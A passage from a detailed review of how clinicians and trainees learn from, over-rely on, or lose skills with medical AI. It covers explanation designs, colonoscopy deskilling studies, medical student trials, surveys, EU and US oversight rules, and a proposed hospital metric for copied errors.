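This gives 36%. With a more accurate AI, explanations would make people worse at predicting it overall. They could still be worthwhile in medicine, where failing to foresee a mistake may do more harm than doubting a correct answer.

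The examples may be less useful than the maps. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 160 people, using photographs that the AI misclassified with confidence. Maps helped people predict these errors more than examples did, and showing both was slightly worse than showing maps alone. None of the three experiments tested whether people themselves got better at classifying images.

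### Two-factor retrieval

Two-factor retrieval gives the reader images to compare instead of reasons. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed readers an X-ray, the AI's diagnosis and four other X-rays on which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The first factor is the system retrieving suitable images, and the second is the reader recognising the same disease in the new X-ray. Readers see the AI's diagnosis without first having to commit to their own, so the design encourages checking but doesn't require it.

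Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options. They saw three X-rays with each of four displays, and the AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays. The last column of the table combines the other two columns in that proportion.

| Display | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | All X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
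| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and retrieved images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper gives 70% as physicians' overall accuracy with retrieved images, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. On those X-rays, physicians scored 5 points higher with retrieved images than with the plain diagnosis. Each score is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, so the difference is little reason to prefer retrieved images.

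Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they were about as accurate as physicians without AI. But physicians without AI were right only 24% of the time on these harder X-rays, so wrong advice couldn't lower accuracy much, as with the primary care doctors in the skin study. Each physician also saw only about one wrong AI diagnosis per display.

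The paper also highlights that when physicians felt unsure, they were right in about 30% of cases with retrieved images, compared with 10% to 15% with the other AI displays. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have affected which cases they felt unsure about. On average, their confidence hardly differed between right and wrong AI diagnoses, so the images don't seem to have helped them notice errors.

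There was no later test without the system. Retrieved images could plausibly teach, since novices in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) diagnosed more accurately on their own after seeing AI-marked scans without any diagnostic features. Confirmed images have the further advantage of correct labels even when the AI misdiagnoses the new X-ray. But a reader who accepts that diagnosis may still learn to associate the new X-ray with the wrong disease.

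### A missed pneumothorax under each design

In a hypothetical X-ray, a faint line near the top of the left lung is the edge of the lung, which has come slightly away from the chest wall. The line looks a little like a skin fold, but the fine markings of the lung's blood vessels stop at it, which helps to tell the two apart. The AI misses the lung edge and outputs "no pneumothorax". Nobody has tested the three designs on such a case, but we can work out what a trainee might see.

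| Design | What the trainee sees | Possible lesson | Possible false lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Why "no pneumothorax" is supposedly better than another answer | Vessel markings show whether the line is a lung edge | Lines like this are skin folds |
| Bayesian teaching | Four earlier X-rays with the truth and the AI's answers, plus maps | The AI can miss a faint pneumothorax | A dark map means that the lung is normal |
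| Two-factor retrieval | Four confirmed normal X-rays | Normal lungs don't have this line | The new X-ray is normal because it looks much like these |

The effect of the contrastive explanation depends on the foil. If the system can answer only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" and it misses a pneumothorax, the foil has to be the right answer, which might prompt the trainee to look for a lung edge. If the system chooses from a longer list of diseases, the foil could be something else the patient doesn't have, such as a nodule, and the display might never mention pneumothorax.

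The reasons given in the explanation also matter. If the stated reason is that vessel markings reach the chest wall, the trainee can check and see that they don't. If the stated reason is that the lung hasn't collapsed, it is true but doesn't rule out a small pneumothorax, which can leave most of the lung expanded.

With Bayesian teaching, the trainee always sees one pneumothorax that the AI missed, with the correct diagnosis. This is useful because the AI has just made the same kind of mistake. But the program doesn't look for a miss that resembles the new X-ray, so the example might show air at the base of the lung, which wouldn't prompt the trainee to check the top. The AI found nothing around the line in the new X-ray, so the map would be dark there and could draw the trainee's attention away from it.

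To help a trainee catch a pneumothorax in an X-ray that the AI called normal, two-factor retrieval would have to treat "normal" as a diagnosis and retrieve normal X-rays, which Solomon and colleagues didn't test. A careful trainee might notice that none of the four retrieved images has a faint line near the top of the lung, but this would be hard without a confirmed pneumothorax for comparison. Developers could add four X-rays of the most likely alternative, so that the trainee sees examples of both the AI's answer and what it might have missed.

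## What happens to doctors and trainees in practice

A laboratory session with a bad AI lasts minutes, but a doctor may work with the same system for years. The most direct evidence about longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers, so a fall in the rate matters to patients.

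### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on live colonoscopy video. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically only on some days, and doctors who used AI regularly still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared these unassisted colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the software arrived, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

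The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. A comment published with the study called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

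Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If this is right, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less carefully. That seems more plausible than experts losing within three months a skill they had built up over decades.

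The result also casts doubt on some of the evidence in favour of AI. In the later period, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Even with AI, though, the share was 3.1 points lower than before they had AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps. The silent trial at SickKids had a similar problem, because the clinician who served as the comparison had learned from the model.

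### Other explanations for the drop

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI lowered the rate, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have done so. To isolate AI's effect, we would need data from similar centres that didn't introduce it. If their rates had fallen by four points over the same winter, AI would explain at most two points of the six-point fall.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

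Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which hardly changed the result (the odds ratio went from 0.70 to 0.69). The reason for each colonoscopy might have shown whether the centres were now seeing different patients, but it was unknown in 37% of cases. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so we can't tell whether they were in more of a hurry.

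The colonoscopies with AI provide another reason for caution. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, we would expect a rate of about 36% with AI, but it was 25.3%. Unless this AI helped much less than AI did in the trials, whatever lowered the rate also affected the colonoscopies with AI. A change in patients would lower the rate both with and without AI, and so would less careful searching if the AI made up for only part of it.

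The drop was also much larger among female doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. It is hard to see why AI would affect them so much more, and with only five doctors, the cause could be something particular to them or their patients.

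The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall drop only if the four centres' combined rate had been unusually high that autumn by chance.

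Budzyń and Romańczyk argued in an interview published by The Hospitalist that a drop in several centres and among most of the doctors points to a real change in behaviour. But the suspension of screening was nationwide, so it could also have lowered the rate in several centres at once. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, told *Nature* that more studies are needed to confirm the effect (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

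It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half.

### Colonoscopies after the AI was gone

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no deskilling. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

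| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. The group's final detection rate still reflected more than half of the gain, mostly because the mix of doctors had changed. The three with the lowest initial rates did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 in the last. If each doctor had done the same share of the group's colonoscopies in both phases, the final rate would have been 30.1%, slightly below the initial 31.9%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for differences between doctors, also found no lasting change.

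So the less experienced doctors apparently learned nothing from the AI that they could use without it. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage might improve over that time with ordinary practice, so they may even have learned less than they would have without the AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies.

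The Norwegian result for experienced doctors contradicts the Polish study less clearly than it seems to. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The Norwegian data make such a large loss unlikely but are quite compatible with a loss of two or three percentage points.

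The Polish study also tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse in attention. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in finding those.

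Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced. Detection rates in colonoscopies without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some deskilling.

One study found a more favourable result for people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked at how six doctors performed independently after their training. Those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality, but with so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this.

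The colonoscopy studies make it plausible that doctors who regularly use AI search less carefully when they work without it. The evidence that they permanently lose a skill is much weaker.

### Missed polyps and copied mistakes

Even if AI caused the drop in Poland, that would be evidence of deskilling, not of doctors adopting the system's mistakes. Vicente and Matute found such copying, known as bias inheritance, in the laboratory.

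The detection rate can't distinguish between the two. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have only raised adenomas, 8 have only flat ones, and a doctor initially finds them all. The doctor then uses an AI that finds raised adenomas well but often misses flat ones. Some months later, the doctor works alone and finds adenomas in only 22 of a similar 100 patients.

| What happened | Patients with missed raised adenomas | Patients with missed flat adenomas | Detection rate |
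|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful searching | 4 | 2 | 22% |
| Inherited bias | 0 | 6 | 22% |

In the first case, the doctor misses both kinds at about the same rate, while in the second, the doctor has learned to overlook what the AI overlooks. To tell which has happened, researchers would need to compare the kinds of adenoma the doctor missed with the kinds the AI tends to miss, which Budzyń and colleagues didn't do.

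The two problems may also need different remedies. Budzyń and colleagues mention explainable AI as a possible way to prevent deskilling, but none of the colonoscopy studies tested explanations. An explanation of why the software marked a polyp might keep a doctor more involved while the AI is on, but it wouldn't be available when the AI is off, which is when the Polish doctors' detection rate fell.

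### Students who rated their own thinking

Students have fewer skills to lose, so the main concern is that they never develop them, which is called never-skilling. Developments Today reports that a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* also warns about this. Two studies with seemingly conflicting results, both published in *npj Digital Medicine* that year, measured very different things.

The more optimistic study, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), followed 372 fourth- and fifth-year students from three Chinese medical universities through 12 months of supervised work in hospitals. The students used software that marked possible abnormalities on scans and software that suggested diagnoses. They filled in questionnaires about their use of AI, their understanding of it and their critical thinking at the start, after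 six months and at the end.

Average critical thinking scores rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale. Students who were more involved with AI at the start tended to have higher scores a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. Involvement one standard deviation higher was associated with critical thinking scores 0.24 standard deviations higher.

Yang and colleagues attribute part of this association to students learning how AI works and where it fails. They report that this part makes up 38% of the total association, but their estimates (0.142 out of 0.237) give 60%. This part was largest among students who had more experience with technology and wanted to master the subject, and smallest among those with less experience and less interest in mastery.

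The rise in scores doesn't show that AI improved anyone's diagnoses. All the students used AI, so a year of clinical training alone may explain the rise. The students also rated themselves on statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions", and a student who had learned a false rule from the software could sincerely agree with that.

The questionnaires also overlap. In the one on involvement with AI, students rated how critically they evaluated its recommendations before using them. Students who see themselves as critical thinkers would score highly on both, regardless of the AI's effect on them.

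No one tested whether the students could diagnose patients without AI, so the study can't show whether they learned from its errors or copied them. It still usefully describes a setting where students might learn from those errors. Senior doctors supervised the students and could tell them whether the AI was wrong, whereas the volunteers in Vicente and Matute's experiments had no way to find out. Yang and colleagues warn against assuming that students would benefit without this supervision.

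### Students who read wrong explanations

The less encouraging results come from a randomised trial of 111 students who had finished their basic courses but hadn't begun their main hospital placements. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy.

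Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* that each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often started from true statements and drew a false conclusion, and each promoted a particular wrong answer. The third column of the table is calculated from the share of errors in which students chose that answer.

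| Explanation | Chose the right answer | Chose the promoted wrong answer | Average confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 64% | 1.92 |

On the questions where the misleading explanations were most persuasive, 82% of students chose the answer the explanations supported, compared with 18% of students who had no explanation.

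But the students seem to have known very little about these questions. Without an explanation, they chose the right answer and the promoted wrong answer about equally often, each at about the rate expected from guessing among five options. The trial therefore shows how easily novices follow an explanation when they have no idea of the answer. It is weaker evidence on whether students would abandon something they know because of an explanation.

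Teng and colleagues conclude that false AI explanations harm such novices more than correct ones help them. This comparison is doubtful, because students who read correct explanations did hardly better than guessing. Students in the misleading group were willing to follow explanations, so the correct ones may not have made clear which answer they supported. If so, only the misleading explanations pointed to an answer, and correct ones that named the answer might have helped a great deal.

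The confidence ratings are more worrying. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to check. Students' ratings of their own thinking, like those Yang and colleagues collected, are therefore a poor substitute for a test.

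The reported results cover only questions that students answered with the explanations available, so the trial measured over-reliance, as did the experiments with chest X-rays and moles. A simple follow-up test a week later, with similar questions and no explanations, would have shown whether the students had learned the false reasoning or just followed it.

### Fear of losing skills

Many clinicians worry that AI threatens their skills. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more concerned than others. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* adds that 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's medical students and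 residents.

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The survey questioned 355 clinicians and 254 patients in mid-March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Diagnostic Imaging describes another survey in which only 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills.

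These figures vary partly because the surveys asked different people different questions, and the 88% includes people who were only mildly concerned. More importantly, fear of losing a skill doesn't show whether anyone has lost it. The physicians in the AMA survey mostly used AI for writing notes and summarising information, which is unlikely to make a radiologist worse at reading scans. News reports of the Polish study may have worried some of these physicians.

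People can also lose a skill without noticing. Lenharo describes accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than ten years and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If surveyed before then, they might have shown no concern. Surveys of clinicians therefore can't replace tests of their unaided skills, though they can show whether clinicians would welcome such tests.

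Some hospital leaders doubt that losing old skills will matter much. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 or 20 years, surgeons became able to deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen. This is a fair point about skills that a technology makes unnecessary, but clinicians who use a decision support system still need to be able to do the task themselves, because they are supposed to notice when the system is wrong.

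### Whether clinicians' errors drift towards the system's

No field study has yet measured whether clinicians' errors become more like those of the system they use. The nurse practitioner at SickKids may have started judging cases more like the model, but nobody checked whether she also started making its mistakes.

Measuring accuracy isn't enough to detect whether a clinician has picked up an AI's mistakes. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans alone before using an AI and misjudges 100 of them. The AI makes the same mistake on 20 of those 100. After a year with the AI, the radiologist reads 1,000 similar scans alone and again misjudges 100, but the AI now makes the same mistake on 45 of them. A deskilling study that measured only accuracy would find no change. But the AI used to be right about 80 of the radiologist's 100 errors and is now right about only 55, and the radiologist would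 catch 25 fewer of the AI's errors.

Radiology would be a good field for studying such a change, because hospitals keep the scans. Researchers could collect scans that radiologists had read without the AI, some from before the hospital introduced it and some from after. They could then run the AI on these scans and count how often it made the same mistake as the radiologist. They would need reliable diagnoses for the scans, and a comparison group of radiologists who hadn't used the AI, since errors might become more alike for other reasons. This would be much harder in colonoscopy, because nobody knows about a missed polyp unless someone examines the patient again.

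## What training and oversight can take from these cases

A hospital worried that its radiologists will learn an AI system's mistakes can change how it trains them and check whether they still catch those mistakes. People have proposed ways to do both, and the European Union has written human oversight of AI into law. Researchers have tested few of these measures directly, but the experiments on copying, feedback and explanations are relevant to most of them.

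### AI misreadings as teaching cases

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, has published a proposal by Alexandra Hodder (2025), then a fourth-year medical student, to teach with AI's errors. She suggests that hospitals build libraries of scans that AI has misread and add them to the usual teaching files. In one of her examples, a system marks a dense area on a chest X-ray as an infection, but a radiologist who knows the patient's history recognises it as scarring from surgery. The trainee can then ask what the radiologist had that the system lacked.

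Hodder also imagines a teaching session on subdural haematomas, which are bleeds between the brain and the skull. Residents would review scans that the hospital's system had flagged for bleeding, decide whether they agreed with it, and explain why. She cites no test of the idea, but she thinks it could show residents a wider range of cases faster than reading scans one at a time with a senior colleague, especially if teachers group the cases by type of error.

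The choice of cases would matter a lot. A session built only from flagged scans would include the system's false alarms but none of the bleeds it missed. If every case were an error, a resident could get a perfect score by always disagreeing with the system. If the system is wrong on 5% of real scans, a resident who did that in practice would be wrong on the other 95%. Teachers would need to mix in correct outputs and leave residents to work out which are which.

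Finding the errors is also hard. Hodder mentions Assess-AI, an ACR registry that detects when a system and a radiologist disagree. Either may be wrong, so someone has to confirm the diagnosis before the case can go into a library. The registry can't detect cases where both make the same mistake. These are the cases radiologists most need to see, and a hospital would have to find them through biopsies, operations or later scans.

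### One tumour, worked through

For tumour outlining, a teaching case could have five steps:

1. The trainee outlines the tumour alone.
2. The trainee sees the AI's outline and a map of its uncertainty.
3. The trainee says where the two outlines differ and why.
4. The trainee sees an outline that experts have approved.
5. Some weeks later, the trainee outlines a new scan alone.

Suppose the tumour covers 100 pixels and has a wide rim of swelling. The trainee's outline contains 85 pixels of tumour and 25 of swelling. The AI's outline contains the whole tumour and 40 pixels of swelling, including the 25 that the trainee marked.

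| Part of the scan | Pixels | Trainee | AI | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour that both marked | 85 | Tumour | Tumour | Both |
| Tumour that only the AI marked | 15 | Not tumour | Tumour | AI |
| Swelling that only the AI marked | 15 | Not tumour | Tumour | Trainee |
| Swelling that both marked | 25 | Tumour | Tumour | Neither |

The AI's IoU is 100/140, or 0.71, and the trainee's is 85/125, or 0.68. A trainee who saw only these scores might decide to draw more like the AI, although the AI included more of the swelling.

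In step 3, the trainee discusses the 30 pixels on which the outlines differ, and the AI is right about half of them. The trainee might say of one area, "I left this out because it doesn't light up after the contrast agent." But they don't discuss the 25 pixels of swelling, because both outlines include them. The trainee may start to doubt those pixels if the map shows them in yellow, but if it shows them in red, the trainee learns of the mistake only in step 4. If the session ended after the comparison, the trainee could therefore be more confident in a mistake than before.

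The evidence for the five steps is uneven. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment on meals, answering first (as in step 1) didn't help people learn. The evidence for step 2 is the brain tumour experiment, in which bad support did harm when it came without a heat map, but apparently not when it came with one. But the participants drew their outlines with the AI's outline already in view, and the researchers had made the heat maps themselves.

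Step 3 is based on general research on learning, such as Soderstrom and Bjork's finding that people often learn more from harder practice. Step 4 has somewhat better support, from Langkilde and colleagues' prostate study and from the experiments with feedback that Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed.

Step 5 tests whether the other steps worked. It has to use a new scan, and the teacher should measure both the IoU and how much swelling the trainee's outline includes. A comparison group should skip steps 2 and 3 and see only the expert's outline. If that group does equally well, any improvement in outlining came from the expert's correction, not from seeing the AI's mistake. The exercise might still be worthwhile, because trainees would have learned where their hospital's system tends to fail.

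A department could try this without drawing new expert outlines, since scan collections such as BraTS already include them. It would only have to run its own system on those scans.

### Reading before seeing the AI

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, an essay for a blog run by the Radiological Society of North America's journals, Kay Wu (2026) proposes that trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's assessment. The AI would then act as a second reader, and trainees would compare their reasoning with its answer.

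The experiments only partly support this. Answering first has reduced over-reliance in some studies but not in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, and working alone first didn't prevent it in Vicente and Matute's volunteers.

There are better reasons for radiologists to read an image before seeing the AI's advice. Berger found that collecting human and AI judgements separately gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. Reading first also leaves a record of what the radiologist thought without the AI, which a hospital can check against the confirmed diagnosis. This record may slightly understate radiologists' skill, because doctors may detect less when they expect AI support, as they did in the mammogram experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite.

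Wu also wants training to deliberately include work without AI, so that trainees don't fail to develop a skill. Nobody knows how much unaided work is enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did many procedures without AI, and their detection rate without it still fell, although AI may not have been the cause.

Patients can also be worse off when doctors work without AI. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points, as it did on average in the earlier trials, doctors working without it will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies. Radiologists can avoid this problem because scans can be read again later. They can practise on old scans with known diagnoses, or read a new one alone and look at the AI's answer before they sign the report.

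Wu also suggests that an AI could go through thousands of a trainee's readings and look for patterns in the mistakes, which no human supervisor could do. This could be an excellent way to find copied errors, but only if the AI compares the readings with confirmed diagnoses. If it compares them with its own answers, it will count every mistake it shares with the trainee as correct.

### What hospitals said they were doing in 2026

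Hospitals have started to act without waiting for this research. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that they are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Banner Health's president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. The AMA describes two panels where health system leaders discussed approved tools, clear accountability and monitoring.

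A review before launch can keep out a system that makes many errors, but it can't show what trainees will have learned from an approved system after two years. The trainees would also need to be tested later.

Before launching an AI tool, some health systems now design a way to switch it off, Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. This is sensible, but it only protects patients if staff can do the work without the tool. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", according to Tanner. A hospital could test how well its staff manage without the tool by switching it off for a planned day and comparing the results with those of a normal day.

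Other leaders doubt that people can do the checking. Patient Safety Learning quotes Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, who said in May 2026 that humans "are terrible at vigilance of algorithms". Adusumalli also said that relying on a human in the loop for safety isn't sustainable and that there aren't enough humans to do it.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on people who check AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. The company that develops and sells such a system is its provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

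- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

None of this binds makers of medical AI yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

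Even then, many hospitals may keep using systems that weren't designed to meet it. A company that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model under the old rules unless the design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might affect some public hospitals.

Article 14 may also change before it applies to medical AI. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including this article, where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. The European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on the device reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband,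 which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Hospitals that deploy AI already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which roughly means that staff understand the AI they work with. Since July 2026, the law has been explicit that hospitals don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

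### Overseers who agree with the system

Requiring awareness of automation bias is reasonable, but general warnings had only a modest and variable effect in Vicente and Matute's experiments. It is also hard to tell when a provider has met the requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the difficulty of enforcing it and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how system design and context of use cause the bias. A radiologist with four minutes per scan will probably accept more wrong outlines than one with ten, and the company that sold the software doesn't control how much time radiologists have.

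Bias inheritance causes a deeper problem. Article 14 asks overseers to watch out for relying on the AI system, but a radiologist who has learned the system's mistake can repeat it without relying on the system. Suppose a radiologist has come to believe that the bright rim is part of the tumour. The radiologist can ignore the AI's outline, study the scan carefully, and still approve the outline because it looks right. The radiologist could honestly say this was not automation bias. The hospital would have a human check on paper, but the check would fail on the scans where the AI makes this mistake.

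A second overseer wouldn't necessarily help, because two radiologists who had learned from the same system could share its errors. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities could check compliance, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its manual mentions automation bias, but only an experiment could detect the radiologist's mistakes in this example. The tester would give overseers a set of outlines, some wrong in known ways, and count how many of the wrong ones they correct. To detect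 learned errors, the tester would have to repeat the test with new outlines after the overseers had used the system for some time.

### What US regulators ask makers to tell users

US rules on medical AI focus on what users can see and read. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from medical device law if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tumour-outlining system as a device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices tell users that the device uses AI, how well it performed in testing and what its known limitations are.

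The EU article explicitly mentions over-reliance, while the FDA's draft focuses more on describing the particular product. The FDA's approach could be more useful to a radiologist if the maker is specific. A radiologist can learn where to look from a label such as "this system often includes swelling around high-grade tumours", but not from a general warning about automation bias. Researchers could easily test this by giving one group the general warning and another the specific one.

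Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's draft requires anyone to test clinicians' unaided skills after a year of using a system. In the US, advice about users' skills goes mostly to hospitals. A non-binding issue brief from AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, recommends investing in education and systems designed for effective collaboration between people and AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, though this proposal is not binding either.

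### What a hospital could measure

A hospital can find out whether its radiologists are still an independent check on its AI system without waiting for a regulator. It could track how accurate they are without the system, how much their errors overlap with the system's, and what share of the system's wrong outputs they correct.

The overlap is the best sign of copied errors, and a hospital can measure it without thousands of cases if it chooses the scans. It runs the system on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, then picks 50 that the system got wrong and 50 similar ones that it got right. A radiologist reads these 100 scans alone before the hospital introduces the system. A year later, the same radiologist reads 100 new scans chosen in the same way.

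overlap ratio = reader's error rate on scans the system got wrong / reader's error rate on scans the system got right

| | Before the system | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 50 scans the system got wrong | 15 (30%) | 20 (40%) |
| Errors on 50 scans the system got right | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Errors on all 100 scans | 25 | 25 |
| Overlap ratio | 1.5 | 4 |

The ratio starts above 1 because scans that are hard for the system tend to be hard for people too. The total number of errors hasn't changed, but the radiologist's errors now look much more like the system's.

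In ordinary work, the system might be wrong on only 5% of scans. The radiologist's unaided error rate would then have fallen from

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 20% = 20.5%

to

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

A hospital that tracked only unaided accuracy would see a large and real improvement, which benefits the patients this radiologist sees without the system. But the radiologist would now recognise only 60% of the system's errors, down from 70% a year earlier. Whether the change is good overall depends on how much the hospital relies on the radiologist to catch those errors.

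A change of this size in one person could be chance. The hospital would need to pool results from several radiologists and compare them with those of colleagues who haven't used the system.

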